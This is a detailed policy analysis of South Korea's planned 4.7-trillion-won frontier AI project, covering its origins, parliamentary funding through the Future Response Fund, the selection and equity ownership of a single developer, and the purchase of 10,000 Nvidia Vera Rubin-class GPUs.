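# Concentrating chips, data and talent on one developer in South Korea's frontier AI project

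## What South Korea plans and why it changed course

The frontier AI project is a South Korean government plan to build a Korean AI model near the level of the world's best. The Ministry of Science and ICT wants work to start around March 2027, with state money, chips, data and researchers concentrated on one developer. Until now the ministry has divided such support among competing teams. It has not decided whether the developer will be a company, a consortium or a new firm owned jointly by several investors.

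Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung presented the plan to reporters in Seoul on 2 October 2026. The government would invest about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in return for shares, and the participating companies would have to raise matching private money, as Nam reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build other products, such as chatbots or coding assistants. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Training runs on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics, and a large run uses thousands of them for weeks or months. A frontier model is one that performs at or near the best level in the world at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. An open-weight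 model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Many of the strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service.

Most of the money would go to chips. In the budget proposal that the cabinet approved on 1 September, the ministry set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs in the class of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. It put 800 billion won into about one trillion tokens of high-quality training data and 25 billion won into a programme for AI researchers, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The three items total 4.675 trillion won, which becomes 4.7 trillion if rounded and 4.6 trillion if the last digits are dropped. This probably explains why officials and newspapers use both figures for the project.

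Ryu described a choice between giving competing companies more GPUs and deciding to "pool all available resources and concentrate them". The ministry chose the second. A Reuters report of 6 October, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), listed computing chips, data and talent as the resources the government plans to concentrate.

In the transcript by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with American companies and their capital, but thought that about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar sum from investors could produce a model close to the top Chinese open-weight ones. The ministry has not set a performance target. Ryu said it was asking experts what level would persuade the public that the money had been worth spending.

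### The national foundation model project

The ministry already runs a programme with a similar aim, the national foundation model project, known in Korean as Dokpamo. It launched the project in June 2025 to give the country capable AI models of its own. The ministry chose five teams at first, and three remain, as Nam reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026): LG AI Research, part of the LG conglomerate, the telecoms operator SK Telecom, and the startup Upstage. The eliminations, which included Naver, Kakao and Motif Technologies, caused controversy.

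The project is a knockout competition. The ministry supplies the teams with GPUs, data and other resources, evaluates their models in stages and eliminates teams at each stage. Two teams remain after the third evaluation, and their support runs until the end of 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Each finalist was originally going to have 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

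The teams are supposed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models released in the preceding six months. The target therefore rises with every major release abroad. Ryu told reporters that the ministry had described the project from the start as a game with a moving target. The ministry also added ratings by ordinary users from the second evaluation onwards. At the time of the briefing, it was still discussing the criteria for the third evaluation with the companies, and it planned to have them confirm in writing that they had understood the final version. These details come from a second transcript of the briefing, by 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*.

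Officials had lost some confidence in this design by the autumn. Deputy Prime Minister and Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Ryu, speaking about the new project, dismissed "95 percent of a frontier model" as too vague a standard. The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on which tests the evaluators choose and how they combine the scores.

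### Why the ministry changed course

Ryu traced the change to April 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry then began to ask whether the national foundation model project could continue unchanged. It consulted companies and experts from April to mid-June. According to Ryu, they agreed that AI competition had moved to a different level after Mythos, and the ministry concluded that the project was too small to respond.

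The ministry also asked them whether Korea could close the gap by keeping the knockout format and just handing out more GPUs. Ryu said the shared view was that it could not, and that the country had to concentrate its resources to keep up. Companies in the existing competition reportedly told the ministry that frontier work would need an approach like the new project.

The new plan increases the total number of GPUs and gives them all to one developer. Two finalists would have had 1,000 GPUs each, whereas the frontier AI project would have 10,000, which is five times the total and ten times the amount per developer. Ryu's remark that 1,000 GPUs per company are too few to follow the frontier is a good argument for a larger total, but it does not settle whether one developer should have them all, since the same purchase could give two teams 5,000 each. The ministry has relied mainly on the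 consultation to justify choosing a single developer.

Almost everything the public knows about the consultation comes from Ryu's summary, and at least some of the companies the ministry consulted could expect to compete for the money. Lawmakers sought more detail at a parliamentary audit on 6 October, where Bae said that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities, but that not every discussion had minutes, as 서 reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (2026).

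The matter came up again on 23 October, when Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker of the opposition People Power Party, asked why the ministry would not release the draft budget it had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on 29 May. Bae answered that those authorities objected to publication but that lawmakers could inspect the document, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. If Park's date is right, the draft went out about two weeks before the consultation ended. The ministry may still have been undecided, since a draft can change over the summer, but outsiders cannot check the order of events without the document.

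Bae also said at the hearing that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier model to the two finalists of the existing competition. Support per company would then have jumped from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000, and officials expected accusations that the state was favouring particular firms. They therefore decided to hold a separate public call and to invest in equity instead of giving grants. By this account, the frontier AI project was made separate largely for reasons of fairness, and the technical case for a larger effort would have been the same under the first plan.

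In public Bae has mostly given strategic reasons. Bae had argued that Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations while the United States and China compete, according to a Yonhap story published when officials disclosed the investment on 8 September (The Korea Herald, *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model*, 2026). Before parliament in October, Bae also cited cybersecurity threats and problems "facing humanity" that earlier technology could not solve. The security concern dates back to at least July, when Bae announced a security-focused model for the public sector, as Lee reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026).

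Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the idea that circumstances had changed. American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the ministry designed the competition, Han wrote, and "What was lacking was our strategy." This criticism has some weight, because the six-month rule in the 95 percent target shows that the ministry expected foreign models to keep improving. Ryu defended the change by arguing that the pace had exceeded expectations, and that a government may change a policy if it can explain why new circumstances justify it.

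### Two projects side by side

The older project's future was unclear for several days. In late September, Korean media reported that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the third evaluation. Bae replied on Facebook on 29 September that the evaluation would go ahead and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time. The ministry was less firm, saying it had not decided whether to terminate the project.

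Ryu was asked about this repeatedly on 2 October. "We will select two. That is certain," Ryu said of the finalists, as quoted by Jie (2026) in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*. But Ryu also said the government would raise the older project's goal to the frontier level and was still considering whether to support the two finalists as originally planned. Some listeners could reasonably conclude that the new project was absorbing the old one, though Ryu preferred to speak of evolution, or of spreading the results more widely.

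Late that night the ministry clarified that it would select the two finalists through the third evaluation in February 2027 and continue to the fourth round of support, as planned. It said the frontier AI project was new and separate, and would neither stop nor replace the national foundation model project. The ministry admitted that it had caused confusion while trying to explain that the two projects were still connected.

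Nam's article on the briefing follows the earlier schedule, in which the finalists would be chosen at the end of 2026. The ministry's later statement gives February 2027, which fits with the third stage running until the end of January.

The finalists will be able to choose between joining the frontier AI project and adapting their models for particular industries. Joining is not automatic, and other companies may apply too. Bae has defended this division of labour by arguing that many industrial users do not need a massive frontier model and do better with one that suits their field in cost, speed and security.

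The two projects nevertheless have similar stated goals. Bae told parliament on 6 October that the national foundation model project should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, as Lee reported in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Ryu's benchmark for the frontier AI project is the best Chinese open-weight models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public institutions to prefer the frontier model once it exists, and doubts that the older project will then be worth continuing. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asked the government to define what it wants from the new model and how long development should take, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Neither Ryu nor Bae had answered Choi by late October.

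### The budget vote and the calendar for 2027

The ministry could not open the call for applicants before parliament approved the money. Nam reported that an outline of the application criteria would appear in October. In the middle of that month, 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, still found no clear selection criteria or terms of support. On 2 October, Choi Dong-won, the ministry official responsible for AI infrastructure policy, had said that the budget process did not allow an earlier announcement.

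The money is to come from the Future Response Fund, a new government fund for long-term investment, as 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) first reported in September. The fund became the most disputed part of the 2027 budget. The parties agreed to create it but cut its spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, and on 2 December the National Assembly passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026).

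The cut seems to have left the frontier AI project intact. Much of it came from moving 11 programmes, including a child allowance and grants for marriage and childbirth, to the general budget or other funds, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026). Parliament also limited how far the government can change the fund's spending without a vote.

The science ministry's AI budget stayed at the 9.4 trillion won proposed in September, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). Of that, 4.6 trillion won goes to GPUs, data and talent for a top-level Korean model, a figure that also appears in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). This matches the September items, although rounding could hide a small change. The ministry's share of the Future Response Fund is 8.3 trillion won, so the project would use more than half of that share.

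| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | The ministry launches the national foundation model project | Nam |
| April 2026 | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview; the ministry begins its review | 이 |
| April to mid-June 2026 | The ministry consults companies and experts | 이 |
| 1 September 2026 | The cabinet approves the budget proposal, including 10,000 GPUs | 서 |
| 8 September 2026 | Officials disclose the investment of 4.7 trillion won | The Korea Herald |
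| 2 October 2026 | Ryu presents the frontier AI project; the ministry issues its clarification at night | 이 |
| 23 October 2026 | Bae tells parliament that the two finalists were the first choice to build the model | 서 |
| 2 December 2026 | The National Assembly passes the 2027 budget | 박 |
| December 2026 (planned) | The ministry opens the call for the frontier AI project | 안 |
| End of January 2027 (planned) | The third stage of the national foundation model project ends | 이 |
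| Mid-February 2027 (planned) | The ministry names the two finalists | 이 |
| February 2027 at the earliest (planned) | The ministry chooses who receives the equity investment | 이 |
| March 2027 (planned) | Work on the frontier model starts | 凤凰网 |
| End of 2027 (planned) | Support for the two finalists ends | 이 |

The call did not appear to be public in the first days of December. The ministry wants to open it that month and to take the results of the February evaluation into account when it chooses the developer. Companies would thus have to apply, and perhaps form alliances, before anyone knows which two teams have won the older competition. An industry expert who had served as an evaluator in that competition told 이 that participants were bound to find this confusing. The schedule is also tight. A December call leaves only about two months before the earliest selection date, and the state-owned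 Korea Development Bank has to vet the investment, which Ryu expects to take considerable time.

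## How the developer will be chosen, financed and owned

Five steps must happen in order before the developer starts training a model: parliament approves the money, the ministry publishes a call, evaluators compare the applicants, the Korea Development Bank reviews the investment, and the state buys its shares. By early December 2026, only the first step was complete. This order comes from what officials have told reporters and lawmakers. The ministry does not appear to have published rules for the project, so some steps could still overlap or change places.

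### Budget approval and the Future Response Fund

The project depended on two votes in parliament on 2 December. Lawmakers passed the 2027 budget, and they passed the act creating the Future Response Fund by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The fund was more divisive than the budget, which 34 members opposed.

A semiconductor boom has brought South Korea far more tax revenue than usual, and the government pays the revenue above the trend of the past ten years into the fund. It described the fund as a platform for strategic investment and a reserve for years when revenue falls, as 김 reported in *[2027 예산안]총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* (2026). The September proposal was for 162.3 trillion won. After the government added part of the 2026 surplus, the total reached 201.5 trillion won, of which 39 trillion is for programmes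 in 2027 and 129.2 trillion for the reserve, according to 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*.

Four accounts fund the programmes, covering young people, new sources of growth, the regions, and education and talent. The growth account has 13.7 trillion won. Under the draft law, as 이 described it in October, this account can lend and buy shares as well as give grants, and the government planned to use that power for the frontier AI project. If the project's full 4.7 trillion won comes from the growth account, it will use about a third of the account's money.

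The parties had argued about the fund since the summer. The ruling Democratic Party called it a reservoir that would stabilise public finances, while the opposition People Power Party said it was a way to get round the rules, as 신 reported in *미래대응기금 두고 여야 충돌…“재정 안정화 저수지” vs “편법 저수지”* (2026). The parliamentary committee responsible for public finances gave the critics some support in a review, warning that the fund's income was unstable, that the government would have wide discretion and that parliament's control would be weak, according to 권 in *미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약… 국회 재정통제성도 약화 가능성* (2026).

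Much of the concern about control was over a rule in the original bill that let the government change up to 30 percent of spending without asking parliament (이, *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게*, September 2026). The parties lowered the limit to 20 percent in their deal of 2 December (박, *여야, 825조원 내년 예산안 합의…미래대응기금 자체 변경 한도 20%로*, 2026). The limit applies separately to each major spending item, and many of these run to trillions of won, so the government can still move large sums alone. 임 found that critics continued to compare the fund to pocket money.

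If the frontier AI project counts as one item of 4.7 trillion won, the old limit would have let the government add or remove about 1.4 trillion won, and the new limit allows about 940 billion. Even the lower amount is more than the 800 billion won planned for training data. If the project is part of a broader item, the government can move money more freely between it and the other projects in that item. Parliament has therefore approved the investment without fixing its exact size.

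The fund's later income is less certain. The National Assembly Budget Office, which advises parliament on public finances, expects tax revenue to exceed its trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. The reserve could pay for further investment in those years, although youth support and other continuing programmes would also need it. A company has to keep training new models to stay near the frontier, so it might ask the state for more capital just when the fund stops receiving new money.

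### Whether parliament changed the project's budget

After the December vote, 박 put funding for the project's GPUs, data and talent at 4.6 trillion won, compared with 4.7 trillion won in the September proposal. From these figures, parliament appears to have cut 100 billion won.

It probably did not, because the exact sum in September was 4.675 trillion won and the difference may be only rounding. A 6 October headline about the parliamentary audit had also used 4.6 trillion won, eight weeks before the vote. Parliament raised the ministry's total 2027 budget by 81.5 billion won, to 29.729 trillion won.

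Parliament may have made a small cut. If the ministry rounded its December figure to the nearest 100 billion won, the true amount was between 4.55 and 4.65 trillion, and parliament removed between 25 and 125 billion, which is less than 3 percent. Reports after the vote do not list equity separately, so the exact sum for shares is unknown.

It is also unclear how the budget items relate to the shares. Officials describe the 4.7 trillion won as an equity investment, but the September budget divides almost the same amount into chips, data and a programme for researchers. The state could pay cash for shares and leave the company to buy what it needs, or it could buy the chips and data itself and hand them over in return for shares. In either case the company would own the chips, and creditors could have a claim on them if it failed. If the state lent the chips instead, it would still own them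 but would need some other basis for receiving shares. The small programme for researchers may not be part of the equity investment.

### The call and the selection criteria

The application criteria promised for October had not appeared in Korean press coverage by early December. 유 complained that without them, companies could not tell what they would gain by taking part. The ministry planned the call itself for December, so it is not late.

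Ryu wants companies outside the national foundation model project, including startups with strong technology, to have a fair chance of being chosen. According to the transcript by 안, Choi, the official responsible for AI infrastructure policy, said that belonging to that project would not be enough to win and that the ministry was looking for the structure that would use such a large sum most effectively. The ministry is also considering giving the two finalists some preference.

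These principles are hard to combine. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage will have scores from a common evaluation, whereas a company outside the competition will have none. The evaluators could test every applicant's existing model in the same way, but that would measure past work, which most applicants will have done with far fewer chips than the project offers. If the evaluators rely on written plans instead, they will need to know what level of performance the ministry wants, which it has not set. The published answers also leave open who the evaluators will be and how much weight they will give to technology, finances or benefits for other firms.

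### One company, a consortium or a new company

Officials consistently talk about concentrating resources, but no published rule fixes the number of winners. The wording of the briefings does not settle it either, because Korean nouns usually do not show whether they are singular or plural. The best clue is Ryu's statement that the ministry had not decided which firm would lead the project as the anchor company or how the participating companies would be grouped. This suggests one group under one leader, but 이 reported that the ministry regarded the project's structure, the selection method and the form of investment as undecided.

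The state could invest in an existing company, which could start quickly because it already has managers, researchers and working software. The government would have to agree with the owners on what the company was worth before the investment, and it would also become part-owner of the company's other businesses. If it invested in SK Telecom, for example, its stake would be mostly in mobile networks, the company's main business.

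A consortium is a group of firms that divide the work by contract. In August the ministry chose three consortia, those of Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to provide AI chatbots and agents to the general public, as 서 reported. A consortium normally has no shares of its own, so for the state to invest in one, it would have to buy shares in the leading firm or in several members, or the members would have to found a company together.

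That last option is a special purpose company, which its investors set up and own for a single project. Ryu said people had naturally inferred from the decision to use equity that there would be such a company. It would keep the state's money and the rights to the model separate from the founders' other businesses, and the value of its shares would depend only on the project. But it would start without staff or technology, so the founders would have to lend it researchers and license their earlier models to it. They would also have to agree on who may use the new model. Some founders would compete with each other in their other businesses, which could slow these agreements. Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry was still discussing whether to set up a special purpose company or invest in another way.

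### Why the ministry replaced the grant with equity

Bae told the same hearing that the ministry first planned to give grants to the two finalists but dropped the plan for fear of favouritism. It made the change after talks with the finance authorities, according to 이.

The open call addresses part of the problem, because companies that lost or never entered the older competition can apply. Equity gives the state part ownership of the company, so it can receive dividends or sell its shares, whereas a grant pays for the work and leaves any later profit with the firm.

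Neither change reduces the winner's advantage. The first plan would have supported two firms, and the new one may support a single firm or group with 10,000 chips. Bae's answer is therefore stronger on how the government chooses the winner and what the public gets in return than on whether so much support should go to one developer.

Owning shares also gives the government a conflict of interest. It would profit if public bodies bought the company's services, and it would still be responsible for the national foundation model project and AI policy. Rival firms could reasonably worry that the company would be favoured for public contracts. The ministry could reduce this conflict by letting a separate institution manage the shares, but it has not announced who will hold them.

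Because the state is buying shares, the Korea Development Bank has to review the investment. The evaluators can judge whether a team is able to build the model, but a bank would normally look at the price of the shares and the chance of getting the money back. Getting it back will be difficult because the Korean company would have to compete with strong free alternatives. Customers can already download and run the best Chinese open-weight models, which are Ryu's benchmark. It is not clear whether the bank could overturn the ministry's choice.

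### Private money and the state's share

Ryu asked for private investment "corresponding" to the state's roughly 5 trillion won, which suggests an equal amount, though the Korean word can also mean a proportionate one. Three weeks later Park Jeong-ha, the opposition lawmaker, spoke of 5 trillion won in public money and 11 trillion in private money. Seo also described the project as worth 16 trillion won, but that account of the hearing does not include any comment by Bae on the private sum. The ratio of public to private money should therefore be treated as undecided.

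The difference has a large effect on ownership. The table assumes that every investor buys ordinary shares at the same price. It also includes a case where the money goes into an existing company, using an arbitrary value of 10 trillion won for that company before the investment.

| Version | State money (trillion won) | Private money (trillion won) | State's share of a new company | State's share of an existing company worth 10 trillion won |
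| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ryu, if "corresponding" means equal | 5 | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| Park | 5 | 11 | 31% | 19% |

With 4.7 trillion won of state money instead of 5, the share in a new company under Park's figures falls to 30 percent.

Under South Korea's Commercial Act, shareholders normally elect directors by a majority of the votes at a meeting. They need two thirds to amend the company's articles, approve a merger or dismiss a director, so a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can always block such changes. With exactly 50 percent, the state could block any decision but could not force one through against all the other shareholders. With 30 or 31 percent, it would fall just short of a guaranteed veto on changes that need two thirds, though it might still be the largest shareholder if many private investors divided the rest.

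Even with a small stake, the government could gain more control through an agreement with the other shareholders that lets it veto a sale of the company or the transfer of the model abroad. It could also accept shares with weaker voting rights in return for a better claim on profits. These terms could matter more than the size of the stake, but the ministry has not published any.

The public's financial return depends less on the state's percentage stake than on how the new company's value changes. If the company becomes worth twice what all the investors paid, the state's 5 trillion won becomes 10 trillion, whether it owns half of a smaller company or 31 percent of a larger one. If the company fails, the state can lose its whole investment either way. Private money helps the public mainly by paying for more chips and people, and by showing that investors with their own money at risk expect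 the company to succeed.

But the state's aims could conflict with those of the other owners. Ryu called the model a national security and strategic asset. The government may therefore want to give public bodies cheap access, or to let Korean firms download the model, while private investors will want the company to charge for it. Investors will probably want this settled before they commit several trillion won.

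The state's share can also shrink later. If the company raised another 10 trillion won by selling new shares at the same price and the state bought none, the state's stake would fall from 50 to 25 percent, or from 31 to 19 percent. The government would need new money to keep its share, and forecasts for the fund make it uncertain whether that money would be available after 2028.

Foreign investors could supply some of the private money. Ryu said on 2 October that the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to admit them. Under Park's figures, foreigners who supplied half of the private money would hold 34 percent, more than the state and enough to block fundamental changes. If the public and private sums were equal, supplying half of the private money would give them 25 percent. A foreign veto would be awkward because Bae has justified the project by the need to avoid dependence on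 other countries. The government could cap foreign holdings or offer non-voting shares, but either restriction would leave Korean companies to supply more of the money.

The matching rule also affects who can realistically apply. A startup may have excellent researchers and still be unable to raise 5 trillion won, let alone 11 trillion. If applicants must show the money in advance, large business groups will have a strong advantage despite Ryu's promise of fair access for startups. The ministry could avoid this by choosing the technical team first and looking for investors afterwards. That would take longer, and the state would have to choose a developer without knowing whether private investors would fund it.

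### Park's objections and Bae's replies

Park raised the financing at the audit on 23 October as part of a broader attack on the project. Park argued that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group. Bae replied that the ministry had introduced the open call and the equity investment to prevent this. The reply is relevant to the choice of the winner, but Park's concern also covers the period afterwards, when one company has chips and capital that its Korean competitors cannot match.

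Park also asked whether the search for 11 trillion won would put pressure on firms to invest. The accounts by 서 and 이 contain no direct answer from Bae. The worry is reasonable, since large companies depend on the government for permits, contracts and other support, and may find it hard to refuse a minister's request. Investment made under pressure would also be weak evidence of the project's commercial value. A public call with written terms would lower the risk, especially if companies could see that declining had no consequences for them elsewhere.

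The third dispute was over the planning documents. Park said the ministry had not handed over even an internal proposal for a project that would cost the state 5 trillion won, and argued that it should have been open about the design from the beginning. Bae answered that the ministry had submitted every official record, and that the finance authorities opposed releasing the draft budget because no such draft had gone to parliament before. Lawmakers may inspect the draft, which might show whether the 11 trillion won was ever part of the plan.

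Bae also denied that President Lee Jae-myung had ordered the project, though the ministry had explained it at a fiscal strategy meeting that Lee attended and in a report on its work. Bae said failure could seriously damage the economy and industry, and promised to consult parliament on the best design.

### From selection to the start of work

The ministry is unlikely to choose a developer before late February because it first wants to see the mid-February results of the older competition. That leaves only a few weeks before the planned start in March.

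The bank could begin its review while the evaluators are still comparing applicants. Even then, the government and the winner would have to agree on the price and terms of the shares, and private investors would need their boards' approval. The partners in a special purpose company would also have to found it and move people into it. An existing company could begin preparatory research in March with its own money and receive the state's investment later. For a new company, March seems realistic only if the future partners settle most of the terms before the ministry chooses them.

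## Where the 10,000 chips would come from

Chips account for about 82 percent of the state's planned spending on the frontier AI project. The ministry has set a budget and a quantity but has not announced who will order the chips, when they will arrive or which data centre will house them.

### What 3.85 trillion won buys

The budget works out at 385 million won per chip, or about $285,000 at the exchange rate of the October briefing. A GPU on its own costs far less. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that a chip of the previous generation, Blackwell, would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. HSBC estimated soon afterwards that a complete rack, a cabinet with 72 of these GPUs, would cost about $3 million, or some $42,000 per GPU. Vera Rubin racks probably cost more, but even at three times HSBC's figure, a rack would come to $125,000 per GPU, less than half the ministry's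 budget per chip.

The rest of the money has to cover the network between the racks, storage for the training data, power and cooling equipment, and installation. It may also cover some years of hosting and operation, though the ministry has not published a breakdown.

The state's earlier purchases are a better comparison than the price of a bare chip because they included installation and support for running the machines. 최 (2026) gave the totals for 2025 and 2026 in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*.

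| Purchase | GPUs | State money (trillion won) | Average per GPU (million won) | Average per GPU (dollars, October 2026 rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13,000 | 1.5 | 115 | 85,000 |
| 2026 | 9,704, of which 2,016 Vera Rubin | 2.08 | 214 | 159,000 |
| 2027 (planned) | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class | 3.85 | 385 | 285,000 |

The average price rises steeply, but much of the rise may come from the choice of chip. The other 7,688 GPUs in the 2026 purchase are B300s, a late Blackwell model. If each Vera Rubin chip in that purchase cost 385 million won, the B300s cost about 170 million each, which is plausible for an older product. The new budget therefore looks roughly in line with what the state already pays, though only the contracts could confirm this.

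The government could also end up with fewer chips than planned, as it did in 2026. It had planned to buy 15,000 GPUs that year, according to 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*, but ended up with 9,704. The ministry said that memory and storage had become more expensive, and it also chose newer models. The same proportional shortfall would leave the frontier AI project with about 6,500 chips instead of 10,000.

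Nam reported that the money would provide Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs, but the September budget, as 서 described it, refers to chips of the Vera Rubin "class". The ministry could presumably therefore accept a comparable product from another maker, such as the American company AMD. But most AI developers write their training software for Nvidia's chips, so switching would delay the developer.

### What Nvidia counts as one chip

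Vera Rubin combines a GPU, Rubin, with a general-purpose processor, Vera. Nvidia's main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors that operate as one computer (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). An order for 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 racks. At the ministry's price, each rack would cost 27.7 billion won (about $20.5 million), including its share of everything else.

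Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs, so the same number could mean half as much hardware. Each Rubin GPU is a package containing two large pieces of silicon, called dies. In March 2025 Huang said that Nvidia would count each die as a GPU, and he called the future rack NVL144. By January 2026 Nvidia had returned to counting packages and renamed the same rack NVL72. If the ministry were counting dies, 10,000 GPUs would be 5,000 packages in 70 racks.

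The ministry is almost certainly counting packages rather than individual dies. The headline of 최's June article on the 2026 purchase gives a speed of 35 quadrillion operations per second, which is Nvidia's training figure for a Rubin package with both dies. The price also supports this, since counting dies would double the cost to about $570,000 per package.

### Who would place the order

The ministry does not normally run data centres. In its GPU programme, the ministry and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, a public body that supports the technology sector, invite cloud companies to bid, review their documents and inspect their sites. The ministry then negotiates with the winners over how many GPUs they can supply within the budget, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 2조원 규모 정부 GPU 사업 우선협상대상자에 삼성SDS·네이버클라우드·엘리스그룹*. The companies obtain the chips, install them in their data centres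 and offer the computing power as a service. The winners in 2026 were Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group.

The ministry could use this method again and give the developer access to the machines, or the developer could order the chips itself with the money the state pays for its shares. The choice affects the schedule as well as ownership. The ministry could select cloud companies before it knows who the developer will be, but a developer that needs the state's capital could not order chips until the investment was complete.

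The previous purchase suggests a wait of roughly seven to twelve months. The ministry announced the three cloud companies on 8 June 2026, and Naver Cloud and Samsung SDS expect to start their Vera Rubin services in stages from the first half of 2027, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 엔비디아 베라 루빈 서버 경쟁 막 올랐다…韓도 도입 채비*. If an order placed in March 2027 took as long, the developer would get its first new chips between October 2027 and March 2028. The wait could be shorter this time, because Vera Rubin had only just entered full production when the ministry chose the suppliers in 2026.

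### Nvidia's deliveries and the other buyers

Production has grown quickly. Nvidia announced full production in May 2026, and Dell shipped racks to the American cloud company CoreWeave in June. By late July Nvidia had also delivered racks to Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to 이. On 1 December Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president responsible for large data centres, said shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. If all of them are NVL72 racks, that is 72,000 GPUs a month, and Korea's 139 racks would be about four days of shipments.

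The developer would face a long queue for the chips. Dell alone had $95 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers at the end of July. Japan is buying 27,500 Rubin GPUs for a state-backed project, nearly three times the Korean order. Dell's Korean office said in September that major Korean customers were already discussing and placing orders for the same product, according to 한's interview *[인터뷰] 델 "韓도 베라 루빈 벌써 찾는다…엔드투엔드 지원 앞장설 것"* (2026). A one-time buyer of 10,000 GPUs also has less bargaining power than a cloud company that buys many more every year.

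In July, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address rumours that a later rack would slip from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). The later rack is now called NVL144, which is easily confused with the current rack's old name. A delay to the later rack would not directly hold up the Korean order, but it could lengthen the queue if other buyers ordered the current rack instead of waiting. Without a delay, the Korean developer might switch on its racks just as larger rivals received the later ones.

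### US export rules and the 2025 supply pledge

Nvidia is an American company, so the sale depends on US export law. The United States has aimed its chip controls mainly at China and countries through which chips might reach China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most of the world but exempted South Korea and 17 other partners. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. The June 2026 contracts for 2,016 Vera Rubin chips suggest that the rules then in force did not prevent such sales to Korea.

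Export rules could still change between order and delivery. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, point out that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and argue that other countries' access to the best models depends partly on Washington. A Korean model would reduce that dependence, but its developer would first have to buy chips under American rules. Once the machines were running in Korea, it would be much harder for Washington to take them away with a new export rule, although repairs and replacements would still come from abroad.

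The government also has a general promise of supply from Nvidia. At the end of October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia and its Korean partners announced plans for more than 260,000 GPUs. Naver would get 60,000, and the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would get up to 50,000 each. Every buyer has to pay for its share, and the announcement did not set a delivery date for each batch.

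Nvidia treated the 13,000 GPUs of the 2025 purchase as the first part of the government's 50,000-GPU share. The 9,704 from 2026 bring the total to 22,704, or 45 percent of that share, and the frontier AI project's 10,000 would raise it to 65 percent. These totals count contracts, which are easier to trace than deliveries. Fewer chips have arrived, since the 2,016 Vera Rubin chips are not due to enter service until 2027. The totals also leave out the four business groups, which account for most of the 260,000.

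### Where the chips would run

The Japanese project's 27,500 GPUs will have a 140-megawatt site, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. That is about 5.1 kilowatts per GPU, so 10,000 GPUs would need about 51 megawatts at the same rate.

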